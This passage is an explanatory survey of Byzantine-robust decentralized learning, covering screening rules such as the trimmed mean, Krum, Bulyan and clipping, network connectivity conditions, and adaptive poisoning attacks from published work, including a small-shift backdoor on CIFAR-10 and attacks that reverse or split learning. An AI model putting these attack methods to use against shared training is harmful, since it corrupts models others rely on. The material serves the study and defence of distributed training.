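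where W holds the honest nodes' values, G their gradients, and Y(t) the rewritten weights. The corresponding equation for plain averaging had an extra term for the random values, and the honest weights at a node with faulty neighbours summed to 1 − β. Each row of Y(t) sums to exactly 1. In terms of the random walk used earlier, the walk never reaches a Byzantine node, so the honest nodes do not gradually lose what they have learned.

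The random values still affect the weights in Y(t), which change from round to round and differ between coordinates. If the network has enough links, the product of many such tables approaches one whose rows are all the same. Every honest node then gives honest node i the same long-run weight α_i, and all of them follow a common sequence v(t) that obeys

v(t+1) = v(t) − ρ(t) Σ_i α_i(t) ∇f_i,

which is gradient descent on an uneven average of the honest losses. The Byzantine nodes can influence how uneven the average is, but they cannot add a loss of their own.

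### What the theorem promises

Fang and colleagues prove that honest nodes running BRIDGE with the trimmed mean reach consensus. They also prove that the nodes' common model approaches w*, the model with the lowest expected loss on the population, as training continues and each node's dataset grows.

The result needs several assumptions:

- At most b nodes are Byzantine, and the network meets a connectivity condition described below.
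- The gradients are bounded and change smoothly with the parameters, and the loss on the training examples is bounded.
- All nodes' examples come independently from the same population.
- The loss is strongly convex. For nonconvex losses, it is enough that the expected loss is bowl-shaped around each of its stationary points (the points where its slope is zero), but then the nodes must start close to one of them, and they converge to that point instead of a global minimum.

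Consensus needs only the connectivity condition and smooth, bounded gradients. The assumption about the data makes the uneven weights harmless, because any weighted average of the honest nodes' losses then has its minimum near w*.

Uneven weights increase the error from limited data, which is proportional to √(‖α‖²/N), where ‖α‖² is the sum of the squared weights. If one node has all the weight, the sum is 1 and the network does no better than a node training alone. If all r honest nodes have equal weight, the sum is 1/r and the error matches that of a fault-free network of r nodes. With 50 honest nodes, the error would be about one seventh of a lone node's if all had equal weight, and one fifth if the weight were spread evenly over only 25.

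The theorem doesn't determine where in this range a given network falls, because its bound uses the most uneven weights in any round and coordinate, which nobody knows in advance. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) criticizes earlier trimming methods for lacking evidence that they beat training alone. This is a fair criticism of the theory, but the screened networks clearly beat training alone in the BRIDGE experiments.

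The theorem establishes that BRIDGE converges, but the speed it guarantees is also of little practical use. The bound on how fast the honest nodes agree depends on the number of ways to delete b incoming links at every honest node. For the ten-node complete graph with one faulty node, that number is 8⁹, or about 134 million. The bound then guarantees only that the initial disagreement halves within a number of rounds that has about 1.5 billion digits, whereas real networks agree within a few rounds.

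### Median, Krum and Bulyan

Fang and colleagues also used three other screening rules in steps 2 and 3 of the algorithm, all from earlier work on training with a server.

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value in each coordinate, including the node's own value. In the example, the two middle values are 0.04 and 0.05, so the median is 0.045, the same as the trimmed mean. The two rules often agree in small groups. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) found nearly identical results for them with four participants, where both average the two middle values. The median doesn't need a value for b, but it discards more honest information than the trimmed mean when b is small.

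Krum works on whole vectors. For each candidate vector, the node adds up the distances to the |N_j| − b − 2 nearest other vectors, then adopts the neighbour's vector with the smallest total. Bulyan first applies Krum repeatedly to select |N_j| − 2b neighbours, then takes the trimmed mean of their vectors. It needs the second stage because a vector can be close to the others overall and still have one badly wrong coordinate.

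| Rule | Neighbours needed | With b = 1 | With b = 10 | Work per round for n neighbours and d parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 2b + 1 | 3 | 21 | proportional to nd |
| Median | 1 | 1 | 1 | proportional to nd |
| Krum | b + 3 | 4 | 13 | proportional to n²d |
| Bulyan | max(4b, 3b + 2) + 1 | 6 | 41 | proportional to n²d |

These minimum numbers of neighbours let each rule run but do not guarantee that it is safe. With 13 neighbours and b = 10, Krum scores each vector by its distance to the single nearest other vector. Two Byzantine nodes that sent the same vector would score zero and be selected, but nodes broadcasting independent random values would not, since two uniform vectors of 7,840 coordinates lie about 36 apart. The aircraft-engine study makes the same distinction for its four participants: Krum runs and works well there, but the setup does not meet the conditions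 of its resilience theorem. For training with a server, Yang and colleagues list the stricter requirement of at least 2b + 3 nodes.

### Why distance gives a random vector away

A vector of random values looks abnormal even though any single value in it may look normal. Suppose the honest values in every coordinate have mean 0.04 and standard deviation 0.0141, as in the example. An honest vector of the MNIST classifier's 7,840 weights then lies about 0.0141 × √7,840 ≈ 1.25 from the honest mean.

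For a uniform value on [0, 1], the expected squared distance from 0.04 is 1/12 + 0.46² ≈ 0.295. A vector of 7,840 such values is therefore about √(7,840 × 0.295) ≈ 48 away from a vector with 0.04 in every coordinate, with a standard deviation of about 0.25 between draws. About 4% of the coordinates, or some 310, fall within the honest range of 0.02 to 0.06. The chance that all 7,840 do is about one in 10^10,960.

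A node doesn't have the honest mean, but it can measure distances between the vectors it has. In the ten-node network, two honest vectors are about 1.8 apart, while a random vector is about 48 from any honest one. Krum adds up six distances per candidate here, so an honest vector scores about 11 and the random one about 290. Any rule that uses distance will easily reject the random vector. This applies only to messages chosen without using the honest nodes' values, since an attacker who knows those values can send something much closer.

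Besides rejecting the false vector, the node must combine the honest ones well. The next table shows roughly how far each rule's output is from the honest mean after one round in the ten-node network, assuming the honest values follow a bell curve.

| What the node does | Distance from the honest mean |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 4.8 |
| Krum | 1.25 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.3 |
| Trimmed mean, b = 1 | 0.24 |
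| Drop the farthest vector, average the rest | 0 |

Krum removes the random vector completely but still does worse than the two coordinate-wise rules, which let some of the random values through. Krum returns one node's vector, so it loses the benefit of averaging. It also trailed the trimmed mean in the BRIDGE tests, which Fang and colleagues attribute to the trimmed mean keeping information from more neighbours.

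Dropping the farthest vector is the best choice in this table, but only because the fault is so obvious. With no faulty node, the same rule would discard an honest vector each round.

### How good can a rule be in the worst case?

Random values are an easy test, so theorists compare rules by their worst case. *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) states the usual measure, κ, for n vectors of which up to f may be false. A rule has robustness κ if the squared distance between its output and the honest average is never more than κ times the honest vectors' average squared distance from that average, so a lower κ is better. For the six numbers in the example, the ratio of these two squared distances is 0.125 for the trimmed mean and about 87 for plain averaging. A larger false value would raise the ratio for plain averaging without limit.

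No rule can have a worst-case κ below f/(n − 2f), which is 0.125 for ten vectors with one false. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, showed that Krum's κ for this case is between 0.8 and 6.6. MultiKrum, which averages the m vectors with the best Krum scores instead of keeping one, has a κ between 0.5 and 2.6 when it averages nine of the ten. Practitioners had preferred MultiKrum for years, but according to Bareilles and colleagues, nobody had proved it robust before. The ranges overlap, so they don't prove that MultiKrum is better in the worst case, but they do show that Krum's κ is far above the minimum when few vectors are false.

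A larger model is not automatically harder to protect with a trimmed mean, provided that the honest nodes stay close together. If a coordinate-wise rule satisfies the squared inequality above in every coordinate with the same κ, adding up the coordinates gives the same κ for the whole vector. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) gives a bound for the coordinate-wise median that grows with √d, which is about 89 for the MNIST classifier. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors, has no such factor. The paper traces the √d to its definition of robustness, which compares distances instead of squared distances, and the factor disappears under the squared definition.

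### Clipping

Clipping shortens a suspicious message instead of discarding it. In ClippedGossip, the method of He and colleagues, node i subtracts its own vector from each neighbour's and scales any difference longer than a radius τ down to length τ. It then adds the weighted differences to its own vector, so no neighbour can move it by more than that neighbour's weight times τ in a round. In the ten-node network, τ = 1.8 is about the distance between two honest vectors. With this radius, the random vector moves each node by at most 0.18 per round, instead of 4.8.

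Whether clipping works depends on the radius τ. With a fixed radius, the pull of 0.18 recurs in every round while the gradient steps shrink, so a random broadcaster would still drag the honest nodes away, only more slowly. *Robust Distributed Estimation* (2025) proves a related result for nodes that exchange values in pairs, where some nodes start with corrupted data. With a fixed radius, the nodes end at the average of all starting values, including the corrupted ones.

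The radius therefore has to shrink as the honest nodes' values get closer together. The theoretical choice of radius depends on facts about the honest nodes that no node can observe, an objection Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024) raise in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*. In practice, He and colleagues set the radius from the distances to a node's closest neighbours, and report that small errors in it made little difference.

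A node can also drop any message beyond the radius instead of shortening it. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) proves that dropping does nearly as well as clipping on sparse networks, where the two methods' conditions on the Byzantine weight differ only by a constant factor. Dropping should do better against a random broadcaster, since a dropped message has no influence.

### How many links does the network need?

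The ten-node ring cannot use the trimmed mean even with b = 1, because each node has only two neighbours and trimming would discard both their values. If every node has enough neighbours, trimming can still cut the only path by which information passes from one part of the network to another.

The BRIDGE theorem places a condition on the network's reduced graphs. A reduced graph is what remains after removing all the Byzantine nodes and then any b of the remaining incoming links at each honest node. Every reduced graph must contain at least b + 1 nodes that can each reach every other node in the graph.

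On a complete graph with M nodes, the condition reduces to M > 3b. Each honest node keeps M − 2b − 1 incoming links, so a group that receives nothing from outside must have at least M − 2b members. If M > 3b, there are too few honest nodes to form two such groups, so information from the one group reaches every honest node. If M ≤ 3b, the honest nodes can split into two groups that receive nothing from each other. The Byzantine generals problem has the same one-third limit.

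For other graphs the condition is hard to check, because the number of reduced graphs grows quickly. In the first version of BRIDGE, Yang and Bajwa call efficient checking an open problem. They rely on the observation that random networks usually meet the condition if the least connected node has more than 2b neighbours.

One way around the difficulty is to build the network so that it meets the condition. Researchers who study agreement without learning call a graph r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of nodes, at least one group contains a node with r or more neighbours outside its own group. *Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs* (2024) cites the standard result that (2b + 1)-robustness is enough for trimming-based agreement with b misbehaving nodes. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) shows how to reach the highest possible robustness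 with the fewest links. A ten-node graph can be at most 5-robust, which guarantees safety against two Byzantine nodes. The complete ten-node graph tolerates three, so the condition is somewhat stricter than necessary.

Gaucher and colleagues replace the counting with a single number, the algebraic connectivity of the honest part of the network, which is the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the links between honest nodes. It is small when those links have a bottleneck. The best rules need it to be at least twice the largest Byzantine weight that any honest node faces, and no method can guarantee robustness below that limit. With a weight of 1 on every link, the nine honest nodes of the complete graph have a connectivity of 9, and the limit is 2. In the ring, the nine honest nodes form a chain with a connectivity of only 0.12, far below the limit. A computer can calculate the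 connectivity quickly, but only if it is given the placement of the Byzantine nodes, which the honest nodes do not know.

### Choosing b

A node running the trimmed mean must set in advance an upper limit, b, on its number of Byzantine neighbours. Yang and Bajwa point out that it doesn't need the exact number. If b is too high, the node discards honest values unnecessarily and needs more links. With nine neighbours and b = 4, it averages its own value with only one other.

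Setting b too low is worse. Suppose two nodes in the ten-node network broadcast random values and every honest node uses b = 1. If the honest parameters are near zero, both random values usually land above them. Each honest node then discards the larger one and averages in the smaller one with a weight of 1/8. The smaller value has a mean of 1/3, so the honest parameters rise by about 0.04 per round, compared with 0.1 under plain averaging.

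As the honest value m rises, the two random values fall on opposite sides of it more often, and the node then discards both. The average push is ((1 − m)³ − m³)/24 per round, which reaches zero only at m = 1/2. Once the step size is small, the honest nodes therefore drift to the same point as under plain averaging. Trimming with b set one too low slows the failure but doesn't prevent it.

Unlike Krum and Bulyan, the median doesn't need a value for b, and the penalty for using it is small in the one-round comparison above. Setting b too low matters less for Krum when the Byzantine vectors are random and independent, because they are, for practical purposes, as far from each other as from the honest ones.

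### When honest nodes disagree

All these rules assume that honest messages resemble each other. If the nodes hold different kinds of data, an honest message can be the outlier.

Suppose the honest neighbour that sent 0.06 in the example has seen images that the others lack, and sends 0.90 instead. The random value is still 0.83. The node now discards 0.02 and the honest 0.90, and keeps the false 0.83. The false value lies between two honest values, as the proof requires, but those two are so far apart that the requirement hardly limits it. Depending on the random draw, the node's result falls between about 0.035 and 0.25, while the honest mean is 0.208. More training data will not help, because the neighbour's value differs for a good reason.

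Screening can lower accuracy even when no node is faulty. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a single connection linked two fully connected groups in a "dumbbell" layout. One group held the digits 0 to 4 and the other 5 to 9. With no attackers, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and a filter by Guo and colleagues all stalled at about 50% accuracy on MNIST. The nodes at the connection discarded the only message with information about the digits their group lacked, because it looked like an outlier. ClippedGossip did as well as plain averaging, since it shortens such a message but keeps its direction.

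Adding a second link between the groups did not fix the other three rules. Bucketing first averages random batches of messages, which makes the honest ones more alike, and then screens the averages. It raised the trimmed mean above 50%, but not to the level of ClippedGossip.

The trimmed mean performed poorly on the dumbbell even when both groups had the same kinds of data. On CIFAR-10, the average model within each group was over 80% accurate, but the average model across both groups was below 30%, because the groups had settled on different solutions. The BRIDGE theorem doesn't cover the dumbbell, which fails the reduced-graph condition because deleting one incoming link at each end of the connection separates the groups.

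Gaucher and colleagues identify a further problem with screening parameters directly on sparse networks. Even a good robust average of a node's neighbourhood is not an average of the whole network, and repeating it gives more weight to some nodes' data than to others'. They recommend screening the differences between a node's vector and its neighbours' vectors, as clipping does. Their guarantees, unlike those for BRIDGE, cover sparse networks whose nodes have different data. The remaining error is still proportional to how much the honest nodes disagree.

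## Why are adaptive attacks stronger than random values?

Screening limits a Byzantine node's influence but does not remove it. A random broadcast uses this remaining influence poorly, because distance rules reject it and its effect on coordinate-wise rules is unrelated to what would harm the model. An adaptive attacker computes its messages from the honest ones, so it can pass as honest or push each weight in the wrong direction for the whole run.

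Researchers developed the basic adaptive attacks against training with a server in 2018 and 2019, in response to screening rules that had withstood cruder attacks. Byzantine nodes in DGD can use the same techniques, along with others that exploit the network.

### Passing for an honest vector

Staying close to the honest values helps an attacker most against distance-based rules such as Krum. In the ten-node network, where honest values have a standard deviation of about 0.014 in each of the 7,840 coordinates, an honest vector lies about 1.25 from the honest mean and a uniform random one about 48. If the Byzantine node instead sends the honest mean with 0.014 added to every coordinate, its vector also lies about 1.25 from the mean. It is about 1.8 from each honest vector, the usual distance between two honest vectors. With a slightly smaller shift, the false vector is closer to the honest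 vectors than they are to each other, so Krum selects it and every honest node adopts it unchanged.

The attacker can also put all of this distance into one weight. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) describes an attack in which the sender copies the honest mean and changes a single coordinate. In the ten-node network, the sender can change that coordinate by up to about 1.25, or 89 honest standard deviations, before Krum selects an honest vector instead. This limit grows with √d, so with a million parameters and the same spread it would be about 14. Krum always rejects a random broadcaster with [0, 1] values, even though that broadcaster never moves any weight that far.

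The attack also works on the geometric median. El Mhamdi and colleagues assumed an attacker who sees all the honest gradients, and found that the attack badly damaged training on MNIST and CIFAR-10. This does not contradict the earlier convergence proofs, which guarantee only that training converges to a point where the loss is flat. A neural network's loss has many such points, and one badly wrong weight can steer training towards one where the model is useless.

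The trimmed mean easily stops this attack because it discards the extreme value in the one coordinate that reveals the sender as Byzantine. El Mhamdi and colleagues introduced Bulyan for this reason.

### Against the trimmed mean, direction matters more than hiding

A false value hidden among the honest ones shifts the trimmed mean less than an obvious outlier does. In the earlier one-coordinate example, the honest values range from 0.02 to 0.06, and any false value above 0.06 raises the node's average to 0.045. A false value of 0.054, one standard deviation above the honest mean, is not trimmed but raises the average only to 0.0435.

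The same holds for larger groups. Suppose 12 of 51 senders are Byzantine, the honest values follow a bell curve, and the receiver discards the 12 highest and 12 lowest values. If all 12 false values are far above the honest ones, the average of the remaining values rises by about 0.51 honest standard deviations. If they are all 1.5 standard deviations above the honest mean, it rises by about 0.47.

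A random broadcaster therefore gets nearly the full push without knowing anything. It lacks control over the direction. Suppose the ten nodes train a softmax classifier with weights near zero and a spread of 0.014. One Byzantine node can then move each weight by about 0.18 × 0.014 ≈ 0.0025 per round through the trimmed mean. The effect on a typical MNIST image, whose pixel values add up to about 102, depends on what the node sends:

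- Values from [0, 1] move nearly every weight up by the same amount. All ten scores rise equally, and no prediction changes.
- Values from (−1, 1) move each weight up or down at random. The gap between two scores changes by about 0.03, in a direction that varies from round to round.
- An adaptive attacker sends very high values for all the weights of digit 0 and very low ones for the other nine digits. The score for 0 rises by about 0.5 relative to every other score, in every round.

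Without opposing gradients, four rounds of the third strategy would reverse a lead of 2 and make the classifier predict 0 for nearly every input.

The gradients counteract a steady push, limiting the error to the value of about 0.18S calculated earlier, where S is the spread of the nodes' own best values. A push that changes sign at random mostly cancels out. At ρλ = 0.01 the weight fluctuates by only about 0.013S, a fourteenth as much, and this shrinks towards zero as the step size does. An attacker therefore does more damage by choosing a harmful direction in each coordinate and keeping to it.

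### How large a push can hide?

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that many small changes can do as much harm as a few large ones. In their setting n workers train on samples from the same population and send their parameters to a server, and an attacker controls m of them. All the corrupted workers send the same vector, with each coordinate equal to

μ + zσ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest values in that coordinate.

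The February 2019 preprint gives a rule for choosing z. The attacker wants its value to be the median. It controls m workers and needs another s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − m honest ones to form a majority, so it picks a value that s honest workers are likely to exceed. The rule sets z to the largest value for which the share of a standard normal distribution below z is less than (n − s)/n. With 24 corrupted workers out of 50, s is 2, the share is 0.96, and z is 1.75.

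A z of 1.75 slightly overstates how far the attacker can shift its value from the mean. Only the 26 honest workers can exceed the attacker's value, and on average only one of them lies more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. Counting honest workers alone gives a share of 24/26 and a z of about 1.43.

The attacker can estimate the mean and standard deviation of the whole group's training results without seeing the honest workers' messages. The corrupted workers hold data from the same population as everyone else, so the attacker can train honestly on their data and use the mean and standard deviation of those results as its estimates.

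Baruch and colleagues first measured how much shift a model can tolerate by shifting every worker's parameters by z standard deviations in every round, with no defence in place.

| Shift z | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST accuracy | 96.1% | 89.0% | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| CIFAR-10 accuracy | 59.6% | 28.4% | 20.9% | 17.5% |

*A Little Is Enough* attributes the difference to CIFAR-10 being a harder task. The workers disagree more about each parameter, so one standard deviation is a larger step. According to the abstract of the published version, the attack works if the variance between workers is high enough.

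They then attacked real defences in a group of 51 workers. On CIFAR-10, with 20% of the workers corrupted and z = 1, Krum lost 66% of its accuracy, Bulyan 52%, the trimmed mean 45% and plain averaging 28%. These must be relative losses, because the model reached only 59.6% without an attack. Krum therefore ended near 20% accuracy and plain averaging near 43%. The order was the same on MNIST, with 12 corrupted workers and z = 1.5.

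Plain averaging did best because it dilutes the attack. When 24% of the workers shift by 1.5 standard deviations, the average shifts by only 0.36 standard deviations. Krum did worst because it adopts the false vector undiluted. Baruch and colleagues do not recommend plain averaging, because a cruder attack defeats it. They point out that an attacker unsure of the defence could have one corrupted worker send a huge vector and use the rest for the hidden attack.

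Small shifts can also plant a backdoor, which random values cannot do. The corrupted workers trained the model to output 0 for any image with a bright square in its corner, while keeping each weight within 0.2 standard deviations of the honest mean. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked on 81% to 95% of the marked images under the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan, compared with 7% under plain averaging.

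### Reversing the direction of learning

Baruch and colleagues kept to one direction but did not choose it for harm, whereas Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) chose theirs for harm in *Fall of Empires*. A gradient step lowers the loss only if the combined vector has a positive inner product with the true gradient, meaning that the two point broadly the same way. Screening rules instead guarantee that the combined vector is not too far from the honest mean. Near the end of training the honest mean is close to zero, so a vector can be close to it and still point the opposite way.

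The attack sends −ε times the honest mean gradient, for some positive ε. Xie and colleagues give two small examples that show how it works:

- The honest gradients are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two Byzantine workers send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, so the model moves the wrong way.
- Six honest gradients run from 0 to 0.5, with a mean of 0.22, and three Byzantine workers all send −0.1. Their identical values are at distance zero from each other, which gives them a Krum score of 0.0244. The best honest score is 0.0304, so Krum picks −0.1.

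Against the median, an attacker only needs to place every false value beyond the honest extreme on the harmful side. If 12 of 25 workers are Byzantine, the median is then the lowest or highest honest value. Xie and colleagues prove that the expected value of this median has the wrong sign whenever the true gradient is less than about 0.29 honest standard deviations from zero. If the honest values follow a bell curve, the threshold rises to about 1.7 standard deviations. The attack therefore gets easier as training improves, because the true gradient shrinks while the noise in the workers' estimates remains.

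In the CIFAR-10 tests, 25 workers trained a convolutional network, with 12 Byzantine workers against the median and 11 against Krum. These are the largest numbers the two rules allow, so the tests are harsh. The median failed at both positive values of ε tested, 0.1 and 10. Krum failed at 0.1, 0.5 and 1 but withstood 10, when the false vectors were far from the honest ones. An attacker who does not know which rule is in use could therefore choose 0.1 and defeat either one.

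This explains why earlier tests made the rules look safer. Blanchard and colleagues had also attacked Krum with a reversed gradient, but they made it very large. The median had passed a test with false labels, and Xie and colleagues suggest that false labels produce values on both sides of the honest ones. Random values from (−1, 1) also fall on both sides.

In DGD, nodes send parameters, so a Byzantine node that sent minus the honest mean would drag the model towards zero instead of reversing its learning. To oppose the learning on a complete graph, it can send y − ε(w̄ − y), where y is the average that all honest nodes computed in the previous round and w̄ is the mean of their new parameters. Since w̄ − y is the honest nodes' latest average step, this message is y plus a step in the opposite direction.

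*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) writes both attacks as the honest mean plus a multiple of a chosen direction. The direction is minus the standard deviation in one attack and minus the mean in the other.

### Why small pushes add up, and how momentum helps

A rule that examines each round separately cannot detect an attack that looks normal in every round. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that every rule without memory has this weakness.

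Suppose 100 workers each send one number per round, and in every round 90 of the numbers are near 0 and 10 are near 3. The workers may all be honest, each with a one-in-ten chance of drawing an unusual batch of data, in which case the true gradient is 0.3. It is also possible that ten Byzantine workers always send 3 and the true gradient is 0. A rule that uses only the numbers must give the same answer in both cases, so its error is at least 0.15 in one of them.

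The error also has the same sign in every round, so training settles where the true gradient is 0.15 instead of zero, and more training does not remove the gap. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that a rule without memory can end up with an excess loss of order δσ²/μ, where δ is the Byzantine share, σ² is the variance of the honest gradients and μ is the curvature of the loss. The excess grows without limit as the loss gets flatter. The result covers Krum, Bulyan, the median and the trimmed mean.

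Using information from past rounds makes it possible to distinguish the two cases in the example. If all the workers are honest, the unusual values come from different workers in different rounds, whereas if ten are Byzantine, they always come from the same ten. This works only if the set of Byzantine workers stays fixed. Karimireddy and colleagues note that no algorithm can avoid the limit if a different set can misbehave each round.

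Their method of remembering is momentum. Each worker sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

m(t) = (1 − θ) g(t) + θ m(t−1).

In the example, with θ close to 1, honest workers who sometimes draw unusual batches would all send values near 0.3, while ten Byzantine workers who kept sending 3 would stand out. Averaging shrinks independent noise but not a steady push. With θ = 0.9, the standard deviation of the honest messages falls to about 23% of its former size, so a push that used to be one standard deviation is now 4.4 standard deviations. With θ = 0.99, it is 14 standard deviations, so the attacker has to make its push smaller to stay hidden.

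Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, even under attack, the gradient shrinks towards zero as training continues if momentum is combined with any sufficiently robust aggregation rule. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, of which 5 were Byzantine, or 11 for the reversed-gradient attack. Momentum generally improved all the rules. The best rule was centred clipping, which limits how far each message can be from the previous round's result. It performed almost as well as training without attackers.

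The proof assumes that all workers draw data from the same population, so their differences are only noise. If two nodes hold different kinds of data, their gradients differ in the same way every round, and averaging over time preserves the difference. Momentum would also do little for BRIDGE as Fang and colleagues describe it, because each node uses the gradient over all its data, which leaves no batch noise to average out. The honest nodes differ because their datasets differ, and an attacker can hide within that difference for the whole run.

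### Keeping neighbours apart

When a server sends every worker the same model, an attacker can only mislead all the workers together. In DGD, a Byzantine node that can send different values to different neighbors can also keep honest nodes from agreeing. Lie He and colleagues designed the dissensus attack to do this.

Under plain averaging, honest node i moves towards its honest neighbours by Σ_k a_ik (x_k − x_i), where x_k is neighbour k's vector and a_ik the weight on it. Its Byzantine neighbours all send it

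x_i − (ε/β_i) Σ_k a_ik (x_k − x_i),

where β_i is the faulty weight at node i. The pull from the false messages is then exactly −ε times the honest pull. At ε = 1 the two cancel and node i learns nothing from its neighbours. At ε = 2 it moves away from them as fast as it should have approached.

On the ten-node ring, each neighbour of the Byzantine node has one other neighbour, which is honest. If the attacker targets a neighbour that holds 0.04 in some coordinate, and the target's honest neighbour holds 0.06, the attacker sends 0.02 at ε = 1. The two messages are equally far from the target's value on opposite sides, so a distance rule cannot distinguish them, and clipping shortens both differences equally. The differences cancel, so the target acts as a stubborn agent, changing only through its own gradient steps.

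The attack is much easier to detect on a dense network. On the ten-node complete graph, the lone attacker has to offset the influence of eight honest neighbours. If honest values have a spread of 0.014 in each of the 7,840 weights, the attacker's message would lie about 11 from the target, while honest vectors lie about 1.8 apart. The message would be closer than a random broadcast, but any distance rule would still reject it.

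He and colleagues also prove that on some networks no defence can work. In the dumbbell layout, for example, suppose one Byzantine node is linked to both groups and all nodes in group A hold 0. In one case group B also holds 0, and the Byzantine node imitates the connection to a third group holding 1. In the other case group B holds 1, and the Byzantine node imitates a group holding 0. In both cases group A sees one neighbouring group with 0 and one with 1, but the true average is 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second. Group A's estimate must therefore be off by at least 0.25 in one of them, even though the Byzantine node controls just two links.

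The weak connection increases the attacker's influence. To measure connection, He and colleagues use the spectral gap γ, the rate at which plain averaging among the honest nodes removes their differences. It is 1 on a complete graph and near 0 for two barely connected groups. The problem gets harder as β_max/γ² grows, where β_max is the largest faulty weight at any honest node. In one of their networks, adding a single random link between the two groups raised γ from 0.0154 to 0.0286, which cuts β_max/γ² by about 70% if β_max stays the same.

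### How many Byzantine neighbours can a network survive?

Gaucher and colleagues used this kind of argument to prove that the honest network's algebraic connectivity must exceed 2b when every link has weight 1 and honest nodes have up to b Byzantine neighbours.

*Achieving Optimal Breakdown for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024), an earlier version of the same work, sketches the proof. The network has three equal groups of nodes, two honest and one Byzantine. Each group is fully connected internally, and every node has exactly b links to each of the other two groups. The algebraic connectivity of the honest part is then 2b, exactly at the limit.

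Suppose group A holds 0 and group B holds 1. The Byzantine group sends −1 to A and 2 to B. Each node in A then receives 1 from b neighbours and −1 from b others. If the neighbours at 1 are honest, the node should move up towards 0.5, and if the neighbours at −1 are honest, it should move down towards −0.5. Any move that helps in one case hurts more in the other, so the node gets the best guarantee by not communicating. These Byzantine messages are the dissensus attack with ε = 1.

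On a complete graph, the condition reduces to the usual one-third limit. For a given connectivity below the limit, it implies only that some network exists on which every algorithm fails, not that all such networks fail.

The same work introduced the spectral heterogeneity attack, which exploits the fact that averaging removes some patterns of disagreement much more slowly than others. When a few links join two honest groups, the slowest pattern has one group above the average and the other below it. These patterns are described by the eigenvectors of the honest network's Laplacian, the matrix that also gives the algebraic connectivity. The attackers use them to decide which way to push each honest node. Spectral heterogeneity coordinates all the pushes across the network, whereas the dissensus attack computes each target's message from its immediate neighborhood.

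Sparse networks also give the attacker more time, because honest nodes need many rounds to agree and the attacker can shift their average a little further in each one. A server removes all disagreement between workers in one step. Gaucher and colleagues bound the total squared shift by 4δ/(γ(1 − δ)²) times the honest nodes' initial variance, where γ is their version of the spectral gap and δ, between 0 and 1, measures the attackers' strength relative to the network's connectivity. At δ = 0.5 this factor is 8 on a complete graph and 80 on a network with γ = 0.1.

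### Which nodes to corrupt

Whether a network is above or below such a limit depends on where the Byzantine nodes are. Most experiments have not let the attacker choose their positions. According to Gabrielli and Tolomei, earlier studies placed Byzantine nodes at random, by hand, or at the end of the list of nodes.

They ask instead which m nodes an attacker should corrupt to move the honest models as far as possible within T rounds. Testing every option is out of the question, since each one needs its own training runs. The score described earlier avoids this, because it needs only the table of averaging weights, W:

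Φ = (1/|H|) Σ_t Σ_{i,k} (W^t)_ik.

Here t runs from 1 to T, i runs over the |H| honest nodes, and k runs over the corrupted ones. The entry (W^t)_ik is the weight that flows from node k to node i in t rounds.

Since W is doubly stochastic, the weight leaving the m corrupted nodes in t rounds equals m minus the weight they keep or pass to one another, so good positions for these nodes are spread out. On the ten-node ring, two adjacent corrupted nodes send a total weight of 2/3 to honest nodes in the first round, while two on opposite sides send 4/3. This advantage fades because the weight is spread evenly after many rounds, and each further round then adds the same amount to the score wherever the corrupted nodes are.

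An earlier method by Piaseczny and colleagues also separated the attackers, but it estimated their influence from path lengths. Gabrielli and Tolomei compute influence directly from the weights. Their score assumes that the network uses plain averaging, and that corrupted nodes also average normally but add a fixed offset to their messages. A random broadcaster ignores its neighbours, so the score only roughly describes its influence.

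### What would a real attacker know?

The attacks differ greatly in the information they need.

| Attack | What the sender uses | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random broadcast | the number of parameters | plain averaging |
| One large coordinate (El Mhamdi and colleagues) | the honest vectors | Krum, geometric median |
| Mean plus z standard deviations (Baruch and colleagues) | honest data on the corrupted nodes | Krum, Bulyan, trimmed mean |
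| Reversed mean (Xie and colleagues) | the honest mean | median, Krum |
| Dissensus (He and colleagues) | the weights and vectors around each target | agreement on sparse networks |
| Spectral heterogeneity (Gaucher and colleagues) | the whole network and the place of every attacker | rules that drop the farthest messages on sparse networks |

Most theoretical work assumes the strongest attacker. He and colleagues let Byzantine nodes know the data, the algorithm and every honest model, and Gaucher and colleagues also let them cooperate. This assumption is sensible for a proof because a defence that survives such an attacker also survives weaker ones, but it may exaggerate the danger in practice.

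Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) argue in *XFED* that cooperation among attackers is the least realistic part of adaptive attacks. Earlier work suggests that an attacker needs to control about 20% of the participants. In a system with a million phones, that means 200,000 devices exchanging information in every round, probably through a central command server. Devices join and leave unpredictably, firewalls may detect the traffic, and losing the command server ends the attack. If the participants are hospitals or companies, the attacker must break into several well-guarded organisations and coordinate them undetected.

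Mouri and colleagues therefore designed an attack in which infected devices do not communicate and need no information about the defence or the other devices. Each infected device trains honestly on its own data, then shifts the result in a harmful direction. It chooses how far to shift based on how the shared model has changed over past rounds. In tests on six datasets, this attack got past eight defences and did more damage than six existing attacks.

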